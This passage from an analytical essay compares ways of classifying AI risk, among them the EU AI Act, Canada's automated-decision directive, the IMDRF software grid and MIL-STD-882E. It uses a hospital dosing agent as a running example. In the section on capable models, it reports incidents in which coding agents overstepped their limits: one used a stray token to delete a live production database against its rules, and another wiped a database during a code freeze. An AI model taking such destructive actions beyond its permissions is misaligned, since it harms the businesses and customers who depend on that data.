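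The reasoning behind all four is that such a system doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. In a benefits office, an AI that finds the rules for an official to apply could be exempt. An AI that recommended refusing a particular claim would be high-risk, even though the official would make the final decision in both cases. Even labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" probably goes beyond a narrow procedural task, because it affects how the official assesses the claim. The exemption therefore depends more on the system's effective authority over the decision than on who formally makes it.

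Splitting a system into small parts doesn't let a provider avoid the high-risk tier. If one agent extracts facts from a claim, another summarises them and a third proposes an outcome, the Commission treats them as one high-risk system, even if the first agent would be exempt by itself.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however small its task. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A tool that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions could be exempt under the condition on patterns, but not if it also evaluated the recruiters' personal characteristics. Simply grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it may not involve judging them or predicting anything about them.

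A system's failure rate does not affect its class. An indexing tool that loses one document in 20 could be exempt, while a tool that recommends benefit decisions would be high-risk even if it were wrong only once in a million cases. In its draft, the Commission rules out any separate assessment of harm beyond the four conditions and acknowledges that an exempt system may still carry some risk.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

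### Oversight and accuracy as separate duties

For high-risk AI systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight and Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must comply with both.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

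The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. A person generally doesn't have to approve each output, so a system may act alone if people can still oversee it effectively. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

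Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand to suit the system's purpose, but it lets the provider choose the numbers.

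If we know only that the ward agent is high-risk, we can't tell whether it may place an order without a pharmacist or how many wrong doses are too many. The high-risk class imposes duties on both authority and reliability but doesn't set a level for either, so it isn't a single scale. Because these duties are in separate articles, an inspector can also find that a system is accurate enough but lacks an adequate means of stopping it, or the reverse.

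The word "appropriate" is vague. European technical standards should eventually make it more concrete, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because of the missing standards. The Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*), changed the dates as follows.

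| Route into the high-risk class | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission's guidelines on classification are not binding. The Commission published a draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

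### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses the tier to determine the human role, rather than the reverse. It applies to federal departments that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions, such as who is eligible for a benefit.

Before a system goes into use, the department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes this as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers produce a score that determines the level. Appendix C of the directive lists the duties for each level.

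| Level | Effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or no impact, brief and reversible | The system | No |
| 2 | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system | Yes |
| 3 | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Only a person | Yes |
| 4 | Very high, permanent and irreversible | Only a person | Yes |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains the peer review requirement, which begins at level 2. At every level, departments must test their data and models for unintended bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. The directive doesn't set a maximum error rate for any level.

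If a department cuts a level 3 system's error rate from one decision in 100 to one in 10,000, the decisions still affect people just as much. The improvement therefore doesn't by itself lower the level, and a person must still make the final decision. The level measures something close to severity, and the directive uses it to set a minimum human role regardless of how reliable the system is.

If the directive applied to the ward, an agent at level 3 or 4 could draft orders but not work alone. The veto version would probably be ruled out too, since it is hard to call an order a person's decision when it went through because nobody objected. At level 1 or 2, the hospital could use any of the three versions. The hospital could not tell from the level how many wrong doses are acceptable.

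The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that the directive covers partial automation, including cases where an officer makes the final decision. A department that adds an officer therefore still has to complete the assessment and meet the duties for the resulting level. The officer's role affects the score somewhat, because the questionnaire asks whether the automation is full or partial.

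The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since reviewed the directive for a fourth time. The wording it proposed in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the rule that the assessment determines which duties in Appendix C apply.

### A grid for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) categorizes software that is itself a medical device by how ill the patient is and what the software's output is for. The FDA's page *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* shows the four resulting categories, of which IV has the highest impact on patients.

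| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive care | Inform care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

IMDRF (2014) explained the terms in a presentation. Software *informs* care if it sets out options or gathers relevant information. It *drives* care if it aids treatment or diagnosis, for example by supporting the safe use of medicines. It *treats or diagnoses* if it provides therapy or detects a disease. A condition is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health.

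Very different software can share a category. Category II includes a program that lists treatment options for a stroke patient, one that helps a doctor adjust the dose for a serious but not critical illness, and one that diagnoses mild acne by itself. Someone who knew only that a program was in category II couldn't tell how ill the patients were or how much the doctor still had to decide. Only category IV corresponds to a single combination of these two factors.

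The grid is equivalent to adding two scores. The software gets one point if it informs care, two if it drives care and three if it treats or diagnoses, plus one to three points for the severity of the patient's condition. A total of six is category IV, five is III, four is II, and anything lower is I. Moving from "treat" to "drive" therefore lowers the total by one point, as does moving from critical patients to serious ones.

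These changes are probably not equivalent. The grid gives the same reduction whether the pharmacist on the ward catches 99% of the agent's errors or 5%. At 99%, the agent can make 100 times as many errors for the same harm, but at 5% the pharmacist makes almost no difference.

It also doesn't specify an error rate. But unlike the single scale based on authority, it is stricter with an agent that drafts orders for injected potassium chloride than with one that orders docusate without review. The first would probably be in category III, because accurate dosing is vital to avoid death, and the second in category II.

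The categories have no legal force by themselves. Greenlight Guru's *SaMD classification*, a guide from a company that sells software to device makers, notes that regulators seldom use them as a standalone system, but that EU guidance maps them to the classes in EU medical device law. IMDRF (2025) built on the framework with a longer document that links specific software features to risk.

### When a score counts as a decision

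Some legal protections apply only when no person makes the decision, which gives organisations a reason to add a person who does very little. The best-known example is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Exceptions apply if a contract requires the automated decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

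The Court of Justice of the EU considered the role of a nominal human decision-maker in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that its clients, rather than SCHUFA, made the decisions.

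In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases.

The Court was also worried that an applicant could have a right to an explanation that nobody was both able and obliged to give. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its calculation, and the lender usually couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information.

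After the SCHUFA judgment, an organisation cannot show that a person made the decision just by having someone sign at the end. How strongly that person relies on the machine's output also matters. The judgment applies to whoever produces the score, even if the signer works for a different company.

Establishing how much an AI influenced a decision is much harder than establishing who signed it. Suppose an AI that recommends benefit decisions is wrong in 1% of cases. An official who checks every case and catches every error would follow the AI 99% of the time, and one who approves everything would follow it 100% of the time. A court could barely tell the two apart by their agreement rates alone, and would need to know what each did when the AI was wrong. As AI systems become more accurate, even careful reviewers will agree with them more often, so high agreement will be weaker evidence of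 undue reliance.

Canada's rule for levels 3 and 4 has a similar weakness, because an officer can formally make every final decision while almost always following the system's recommendation. This does less damage in Canada, because the duties on testing, monitoring and peer review apply regardless of who makes the final decision.

### The ward agent under these rules

The ward agent chooses doses for individual patients, so it would be a medical device in the EU. Rule 11 of the EU's medical device regulation places software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and devices in these classes need an outside assessment. All three versions would therefore be high-risk under the AI Act through the product route, even for docusate.

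The drafting version can't use the Article 6(3) exemption, which the European Commission confirms applies only to listed uses. It would have trouble qualifying anyway, because it recommends a specific dose.

The IMDRF grid separates the versions more. One patient might need rivaroxaban for a blood clot in the lung, a critical condition, while another needs docusate for mild constipation.

| Version | EU AI Act | IMDRF, clot in the lung | IMDRF, mild constipation |
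|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | High-risk | III | I |
| Veto | High-risk | Probably IV | Probably II |
| Solo | High-risk | IV | II |

The drafting version drives care because it supports a pharmacist who decides. The solo version is closer to treating the patient because its order leads directly to therapy. The veto version probably belongs with the solo version because treatment goes ahead without anyone's approval, although a manufacturer could argue that the ten-minute window keeps a person in charge.

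For all three versions, EU law requires the supplier to manage risks, test the agent against thresholds set in advance, declare its accuracy, make oversight possible and have an outside body assess it.

How the supplier meets those duties can depend on the version. For the drafting version, effective oversight might mean displaying the kidney results beside each dose so that the pharmacist can check it. The solo version would need a way to alert staff to unusual orders and let them stop the agent. It should also need to be more accurate to count as "appropriate", because no pharmacist corrects its errors first, but the Act doesn't specify how much more accurate.

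The agent's class as a medical device may change too. The EU guidance matches IMDRF category III with class IIb, and category IV with class III, the strictest. In the case of the patient with the clot, the agent could therefore face a stricter assessment if it moves from drafting to acting alone. The European Commission says the AI Act builds on the risk classes in product law instead of changing them, so the human role can still affect the agent's obligations through its device class.

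Article 22 of the GDPR instead covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The solo version probably falls under it, since a dose of rivaroxaban can affect a patient significantly. The veto version likely does too whenever nobody opens the order. Because the agent uses health data, the hospital would then need the patient's explicit consent or a law based on substantial public interest.

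How the law treats the drafting version depends largely on what the pharmacist does. European data protection authorities expect a meaningful review by someone who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A reviewer with nine seconds per order would struggle to meet that standard. Courts might treat a medical dose differently from a credit score, but a hospital would be unwise to assume that the pharmacist's signature is enough.

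### Why regulators use role as a proxy

The AI Act justifies the exemption on the grounds that a system that only adds a layer to a person's work carries a "consequently lowered risk". This reasoning has some merit. If an AI corrects the grammar of a decision that an official has already made, its mistakes will usually do less harm than those of an AI that made the decision.

A system's role is also easier to establish early than its error rate. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it knows what the system is for but may have little evidence of how often it will fail in use. Demonstrating a low error rate can take months of testing, whereas an inspector can read in the instructions that a system only indexes documents. The European Commission adds that a limited list with exemptions avoids burdening most systems in these areas.

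Some reasons for requiring human involvement have little to do with error rates. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to put their case to an official who can change the decision and answer for it. A more accurate AI wouldn't remove that interest, so human involvement in decisions like these is partly a goal in its own right. This is a better defence of Article 22 and Canada's upper levels than the claim that people catch machines' mistakes, which Green's review of oversight policies gives good reason to doubt.

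Role has clear limits as a proxy for risk. A minor task can cause serious harm, for instance if an indexing tool loses the medical report that would have won someone a disability benefit. The provider also has an incentive to describe its system's task as narrowly as possible. The Commission tries to counter this by interpreting the exemption strictly and looking at systems as a whole, but the authorities must notice a doubtful claim in the database before they can challenge it.

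Other critics think the requirements for high-risk systems are too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave Brussels more time. She criticises the law as a whole, but the exemption gives her complaint some support, because a provider can leave the high-risk class by giving its system a smaller task but not by proving that the system almost never fails. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act avoids this problem by applying the same safety test whether or not a person must be in the car.

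The European Commission can change the exemption conditions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act without rewriting the whole law, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the listed high-risk uses. But the Commission would need evidence about which exempt systems cause harm. That evidence may be scarce because providers of exempt systems don't have to meet the high-risk requirements for logging and accuracy.

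## What goes wrong when one scale carries both, and what can be said for it

Under the EU's exemptions, a system's role is a rough guide to its risk. A single scale goes further because each level ties a role to a required error rate, and two ordinary agents are enough to make such a scale fail.

### Two agents that one order can't rank

An office agent books meeting rooms without human approval. The office tolerates one wrong booking in 100 because the usual result is a double-booked room. A hospital agent drafts orders for rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, for a pharmacist to sign. The hospital tolerates one wrong dose in 100,000, and the pharmacist catches 90% of errors, so the agent may get at most one order in 10,000 wrong.

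The booking agent has more authority than the ward agent, but the ward agent has to be 100 times as reliable. On a single scale, both authority and required reliability rise with the level, so neither agent can be placed above the other. They can't share a level either, because each level fixes one role and one error rate, and the two agents differ in both.

A single scale could still work if its levels could come in any order. Level 4 could then mean "acts alone, one error in 100" and level 5 "needs a signature, one error in 10,000". Each level would still specify both authority and required reliability, but a higher number would no longer mean more authority. Covering every combination of five roles and five error rates would also take 25 levels. A scale on which neither authority nor required reliability ever falls can hold at most nine of those combinations, because going from the lowest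 value of both to the highest takes only eight single steps.

The reversal doesn't depend on these exact figures. The office tolerates 1,000 times as many uncaught errors as the hospital. A pharmacist who catches 90% of errors lets the ward agent make ten times as many as it could without her, which still leaves a hundredfold gap. To close that gap, she would have to catch 99.9%, far more than the pharmacists in the pill-bottle trial did.

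### Advice with too low a standard

A chatbot that only answers questions ranks low on authority because the user decides what to do with the answer. *The Capability Trap*, a blog post about building AI products, puts ChatGPT on the lowest of five levels, where "User drives, AI suggests". The infrastructure it lists for that level is speed, and checks that catch errors before the AI acts don't appear until the third level. A company that followed the list literally would leave a chatbot's answers unchecked, whatever people asked about.

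Some people ask chatbots how to vote. In June 2026, five months before the US midterm elections, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six chatbots for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). For each of ten states, they wrote 15 questions an ordinary voter might ask, on matters like registration, postal voting and identification, and compared the answers with official sources. Of the 900 answers in English, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as November 4, a day late.

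The researchers count 12% of the answers, those that were outdated or wrong, as potentially misleading enough to affect someone's ability to vote. That figure may be too low, because their "incomplete" category includes answers that omit a step and could get a voter's ballot rejected. Performance also varied by model and language. In English, GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Muse Spark 61%. Across all six models, the share was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

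There are reasons to expect fewer errors in ordinary use. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, asked each question once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for answers around a general election, and finds little evidence that conversational AI makes people less informed. But that study tested knowledge of political issues, which doesn't show whether people know voting procedures such as registration deadlines.

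The voter asked because she didn't know the answer, so her authority gives her little protection. Suppose voters notice half of the misleading answers, and we are willing to let one answer in 1,000 mislead someone. Then at most one in 500 of the chatbot's answers may be misleading. The measured rate of 12% is 60 times that limit. The booking agent acts without asking anyone, yet its permitted error rate is five times the chatbot's.

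Zheng and colleagues warn of this danger at the advisory level of their permission scale, noting that advice "can indirectly degrade human decisions". This doesn't mean every chatbot answer needs a strict standard. A bad film recommendation only wastes an evening, even though the user has the same authority over the film as over the vote.

### Counting on the pilot

Expecting a human to respond can also lower the standard for a machine that does act. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

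The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which adjusted the tail to push the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air could activate it. Pilots formally had final authority, since they could stop or reverse the movement at any time with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

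To certify an aircraft in the United States, the manufacturer rates the hazard from each possible malfunction. The rating, such as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, determines how strict the requirements are for equipment, procedures and training. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), that rating assumed the crew would respond in time. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the problem from the movement of the trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the controls. It also expected them to correct the problem at once and, if it continued, to follow a procedure that includes switching off the electric trim.

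A faulty sensor set off MCAS on three flights, two of them by the same aircraft.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first crash | Countered several nose-down movements, switched off the electric trim, tried it again, switched it off for good and trimmed by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements with electric trim, but not the last few fully | Crashed, 189 dead |
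| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, apparently switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it back on shortly before impact | Crashed, 157 dead |

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the tail surface, but it hadn't simulated the sensor fault that caused the movement on the real flights. That fault also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how so many simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said there was a gap between the certification assumptions and the crews' "real-world experiences".

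Some invented figures show how much can depend on an assumption like this. Suppose engineers allow one catastrophe per billion flight hours and expect crews to deal with 9,999 of every 10,000 malfunctions. They can then accept one malfunction per 100,000 hours. If crews deal with only one in three, engineers can accept only about one malfunction per 670 million hours, so the equipment has to be about 6,700 times as reliable. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often crews really succeed, but the required reliability can change enormously while the pilots' authority stays the same.

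The hazard rating has the same weakness, although it isn't an autonomy scale. "Major" combined how bad a malfunction would be with how well the crew would handle it, so someone who saw only the rating couldn't tell how much depended on the crew. The car standard ISO 26262 scores controllability separately for this reason.

A separate score for the crew's response would have given reviewers something specific to question, but it wouldn't have made Boeing's guess correct. Someone would still have had to test pilots with all the alarms going. The NTSB notes that a joint study by industry and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found in 2002 that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop such methods and require manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a failure.

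### A capable model with the wrong key

A scale that mixes capability with authority makes it easy to treat a capable model as a trusted one. Zheng and colleagues give advanced coding agents as an example of C4, their second-highest capability level. Under their scheme, such an agent may take irreversible steps without approval only if the company separately decides to allow it, a decision that a single scale would not require.

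The founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, described an April 2026 incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. It ran into login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for an access token, a kind of password that programs use, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

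The command deleted the live database in nine seconds. When people came to collect rental cars the next morning, a Saturday, the businesses had no record of their bookings. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026). Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

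Crane stressed that PocketOS had been using a flagship model with explicit safety rules, which is a good answer to anyone who might say he should have used a better model. But the model's quality had no effect on what the token allowed. The token let the agent run destructive commands even though its written rules prohibited them unless the user asked.

Nobody seems to have decided that the agent could delete live data. Crane says PocketOS created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could do anything else. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token had access to everything in the account. They disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make it obvious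 which one to choose.

The agent's competence probably made things worse, because a weaker agent might have stopped at the login problem. This one could search the files, recognise a token and write a working command. As agents improve, they will be better at finding permissions that people have accidentally left accessible.

In July 2025, before the PocketOS incident, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) finds that both incidents involved poor separation between the authority to develop software and the authority to change the live system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which records 487 incidents, similarly describes agent failures as the result of a model's behaviour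 combined with its credentials, tools and delegated authority.

### A level that doesn't point to a remedy

If PocketOS had used a single scale and its reviewers had concluded that the agent was above its permitted level, they still wouldn't have known what to change. Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, which would add a person. He also wanted tokens that worked only for particular operations, which would limit the agent's access.

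Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the company extended the 48-hour delay to those commands. The delay makes the same mistake much less severe without requiring anyone's approval or making any model more reliable. According to Fortune, Replit responded to its own incident by separating development databases from live ones and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

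The ward has the same problem. Suppose the hospital's single scale requires a solo agent to make at most one error in 10,000 orders, and the agent makes one in 1,000. The hospital could improve the agent tenfold, add a pharmacist who catches 90% of its errors, or restrict it to docusate. The best choice depends on why the agent fails. If most of the wrong doses come from wrong weights in the charts, weighing the patients may work better. Railway's remedy isn't available once a patient has swallowed the dose.

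*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a case in which a label could easily have led to the wrong remedy. (CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) Three developers had stopped requiring their agents to get approval for each command because the constant requests slowed them down. Their computers held credentials for live databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. No harm followed, because both were temporary tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild.

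A report containing only "approvals disabled" would omit the access to live systems that made the setting dangerous. A manager who read it might turn the approvals back on and leave the credentials in place. The developers would then click through requests all day and, like the testers in Anthropic's study, would probably miss most dangerous commands. Removing the credentials would protect the databases even if nobody was paying attention.

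### The case for a single scale

People have good reasons to use a single scale. Within one job, such as ordering rivaroxaban, authority and required reliability rise together, so one number can put versions of that job in the right order. The pattern may extend somewhat beyond one job. Zheng and colleagues expect actions to become harder to reverse, and failures harder to contain, as a company allows more autonomy.

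The argument about a single job is correct, except in the rare case where the reviewer spoils more doses than she corrects. Even when the order is right, you can't work out the error rates from the levels, because those rates change with the reviewer's catch rate. The argument about different jobs is weaker, because it concerns what an agent at a high level *may* do. An agent that sends meeting reminders can have complete freedom and still be unable to do much damage.

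Simplicity also matters because lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, assess AI systems in a large company, and Zheng and colleagues warn that people may apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. A crude scale applied to every system could easily prevent more harm than a careful one applied to a tenth of them.

This is a strong reason to keep schemes short, but a weaker reason to put everything on one scale. ExxonMobil uses two five-level scales and a separate risk questionnaire, and Zheng and colleagues report that the levels have proven practical. Adding scales doesn't have to multiply the rules. Three scales of five levels have 125 combinations, but if each scale has its own duties, there are only 15 sets of duties to learn. The permitted error rate is an exception because it depends on both the harm and the reviewer, so someone has to calculate it.

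There is little evidence about which approach people apply better. Zheng and colleagues describe one company's experience and leave the consistency of reviewers' judgments for future work. Until someone compares the two, a single scale seems a reasonable way to sort a long list of systems quickly, so that reviewers know where to look first.

A more awkward problem for separate scales is that nobody knows most systems' failure rates. An inspector can learn an agent's role much faster than its error rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that even strong benchmark results don't establish how often incidents will happen in live systems. The registry's 487 incident records don't give a failure rate either, because a rate also requires the number of tasks that agents completed without trouble. Defenders of a single scale can therefore say that it uses the only thing people can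 see, which is the agent's role.

But this argument confuses the reliability a system needs with the reliability it has. The hospital can set its limit for rivaroxaban before the agent has handled any orders, because the limit depends on the harm a wrong dose would cause. If the hospital doesn't know the agent's actual error rate, it can write "unknown" in the record, whereas a level wouldn't show that the rate is unknown. Roles are also harder to observe than they seem because, as in Tempe, a person can be in position without paying attention.

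Part of the argument holds, because limiting a system's authority and access is a sensible precaution when people don't know how often it fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes a similar point, that sparse evidence about how common incidents are doesn't settle how urgent it is to protect an exposed live system. PocketOS could have seen by looking, without knowing an error rate, that a token in a stray file could delete its database. But a company that imposes such a limit for lack of evidence should record that reason, so that it knows when it can lift the limit.

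Fixed triggers are also harder to argue away. If every agent that acts alone needs an outside review, a company can't avoid the review by claiming that its agent is unusually accurate. If authority and reliability are rated separately, the company can argue that high reliability makes up for greater authority, and it will usually know more about the agent than the inspector does. Anthropic's move from fixed lists of safeguards to strong arguments had a similar drawback.

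A trigger doesn't have to cover both questions, though. Canada's directive requires a person to make the final decision at levels 3 and 4, even if the system is rarely wrong. A regulator could add a maximum error rate for the most harmful uses, however closely people supervise them, and a company would have to satisfy both rules. Triggers that depend only on a system's role give companies a reason to describe that role differently, as with the Level 2 loophole for cars and the EU's exemptions for preparatory tasks. Still, a crude trigger that an inspector can check is more useful than a precise error limit if nobody measures the errors.

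Defenders could also make the scale cautious by putting a system at the top if *either* its authority or the possible harm is high. Such a scale wouldn't be too lenient with the ward agent or the chatbot that answers voters' questions, but it would burden systems like the booking agent. At 50 bookings a day, that agent would need about 20 months without a mistake to support an error rate below one in 10,000, instead of six days for one in 100. The top level would also contain both solo agents and closely supervised ones, so readers could no longer tell the human role from a system's level.

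### When one scale is enough

A single scale works if the jobs it covers are similar enough in the harm they can do. The more errors reviewers catch, the more the jobs can differ. If reviewers catch 90% of errors, a reviewed agent can make ten times as many errors as a solo agent in the same job and let through the same number. Solo agents therefore need to be at least as reliable as reviewed agents across jobs, as long as no job tolerates more than ten times as many uncaught errors as another. At a 50% catch rate, the limit falls to a factor of two, and at 5% the jobs must be almost identical in the number of uncaught errors they tolerate.

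The other conditions are more practical:

- Each higher level must actually remove some checking, and someone must measure how much the checking catches.
- The reviewers must do more good than harm.
- People must use the level to decide which duties apply, and look at the system itself to decide what to fix.
- Someone must reassess the level when the job, the tools or the reviewers change.

A ward that orders only rivaroxaban, and regularly plants errors to test its pharmacists, could meet all of these conditions. A hospital with forty different AI tools almost certainly couldn't meet them with one scale for all of them. It could use a separate scale for each kind of job, as long as nobody compared a level 3 in the pharmacy with a level 3 at the booking desk.

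## Schemes that record authority and required reliability separately

A hospital with forty AI tools could use one scheme for all of them if it rated the human role and the stakes separately. The US military has long done something similar with the software in its weapons and vehicles. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, contains the rules.

### From a hazard to an amount of work

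Engineers who follow the standard first look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to an accident. They then rate how bad each accident could be.

| Severity | Injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
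| Negligible | No lost working day | Under $100,000 |

Next, they assign the software to one of five control categories, according to how much it controls and what else could prevent the accident:

1. *Autonomous* software controls hazardous equipment, and no person or other system can reliably step in.
2. *Semi-autonomous* software also controls such equipment, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to work. This category includes displays that an operator must act on immediately.
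3. *Redundant fault tolerant* software issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or supplies information for critical decisions. Several independent safeguards cover each hazard.
4. *Influential* software gives an operator information, but nobody has to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. *No safety impact* software does none of these things.

The engineers then look up the severity and the control category in a matrix, which gives a criticality index from 1 to 5.

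| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the *level of rigour*, which is how much analysis and testing the software needs. If the team leaves that work unfinished, the program manager must either pay for it or prepare a formal case for accepting the resulting risk.

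| Index | Required work | Risk if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | None |

In the ward agent example, a wrong dose of rivaroxaban could kill, so the severity is catastrophic. The solo version would be in category 1 and the veto version in category 2, if ten minutes is long enough to stop an order. Both have an index of 1, so the veto doesn't reduce the required work. The drafting version could get an index of 2, but only if the hospital had several independent safeguards, and one pharmacist's signature probably isn't enough. For docusate, where the harm is negligible, all three versions have an index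 of 4. The matrix therefore requires more work for an agent that drafts rivaroxaban orders than for one that independently orders docusate, while a single scale gets this comparison wrong.

Two very different functions can have the same index. Suppose software closes the gate at a military depot, and nobody can stop it in time if the gate starts to crush someone's hand. The software is autonomous and the harm is marginal, so its index is 3. Another program suggests which helicopter rotor blades to inspect first. A missed crack could cause a fatal crash, but mechanics inspect every blade before a flight anyway. This program is influential and the harm is catastrophic, so its index is also 3.

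The rotor example depends on how we read the definitions. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, points out that influential software supplies "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. On that reading, influential software could never have catastrophic consequences. But advice can still get an index of 3 when the harm is critical, because software that informs critical decisions is in category 3 if it has enough independent safeguards.

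The 2012 edition is still in force with one amendment. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended version as the most current. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a Pentagon working group has found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend either a new edition, 882F, or cancelling the standard and adopting one from outside the government.

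### Rigour instead of a failure rate

MIL-STD-882E uses probabilities for accidents in general, calling an accident "improbable", for example, if the chance is less than about one in a million. For software, it replaces the probability with the control category, because estimating how often one software function will fail is "difficult at best". Engineers usually write software for one application, so they lack the long record of identical parts that they might have for a valve.

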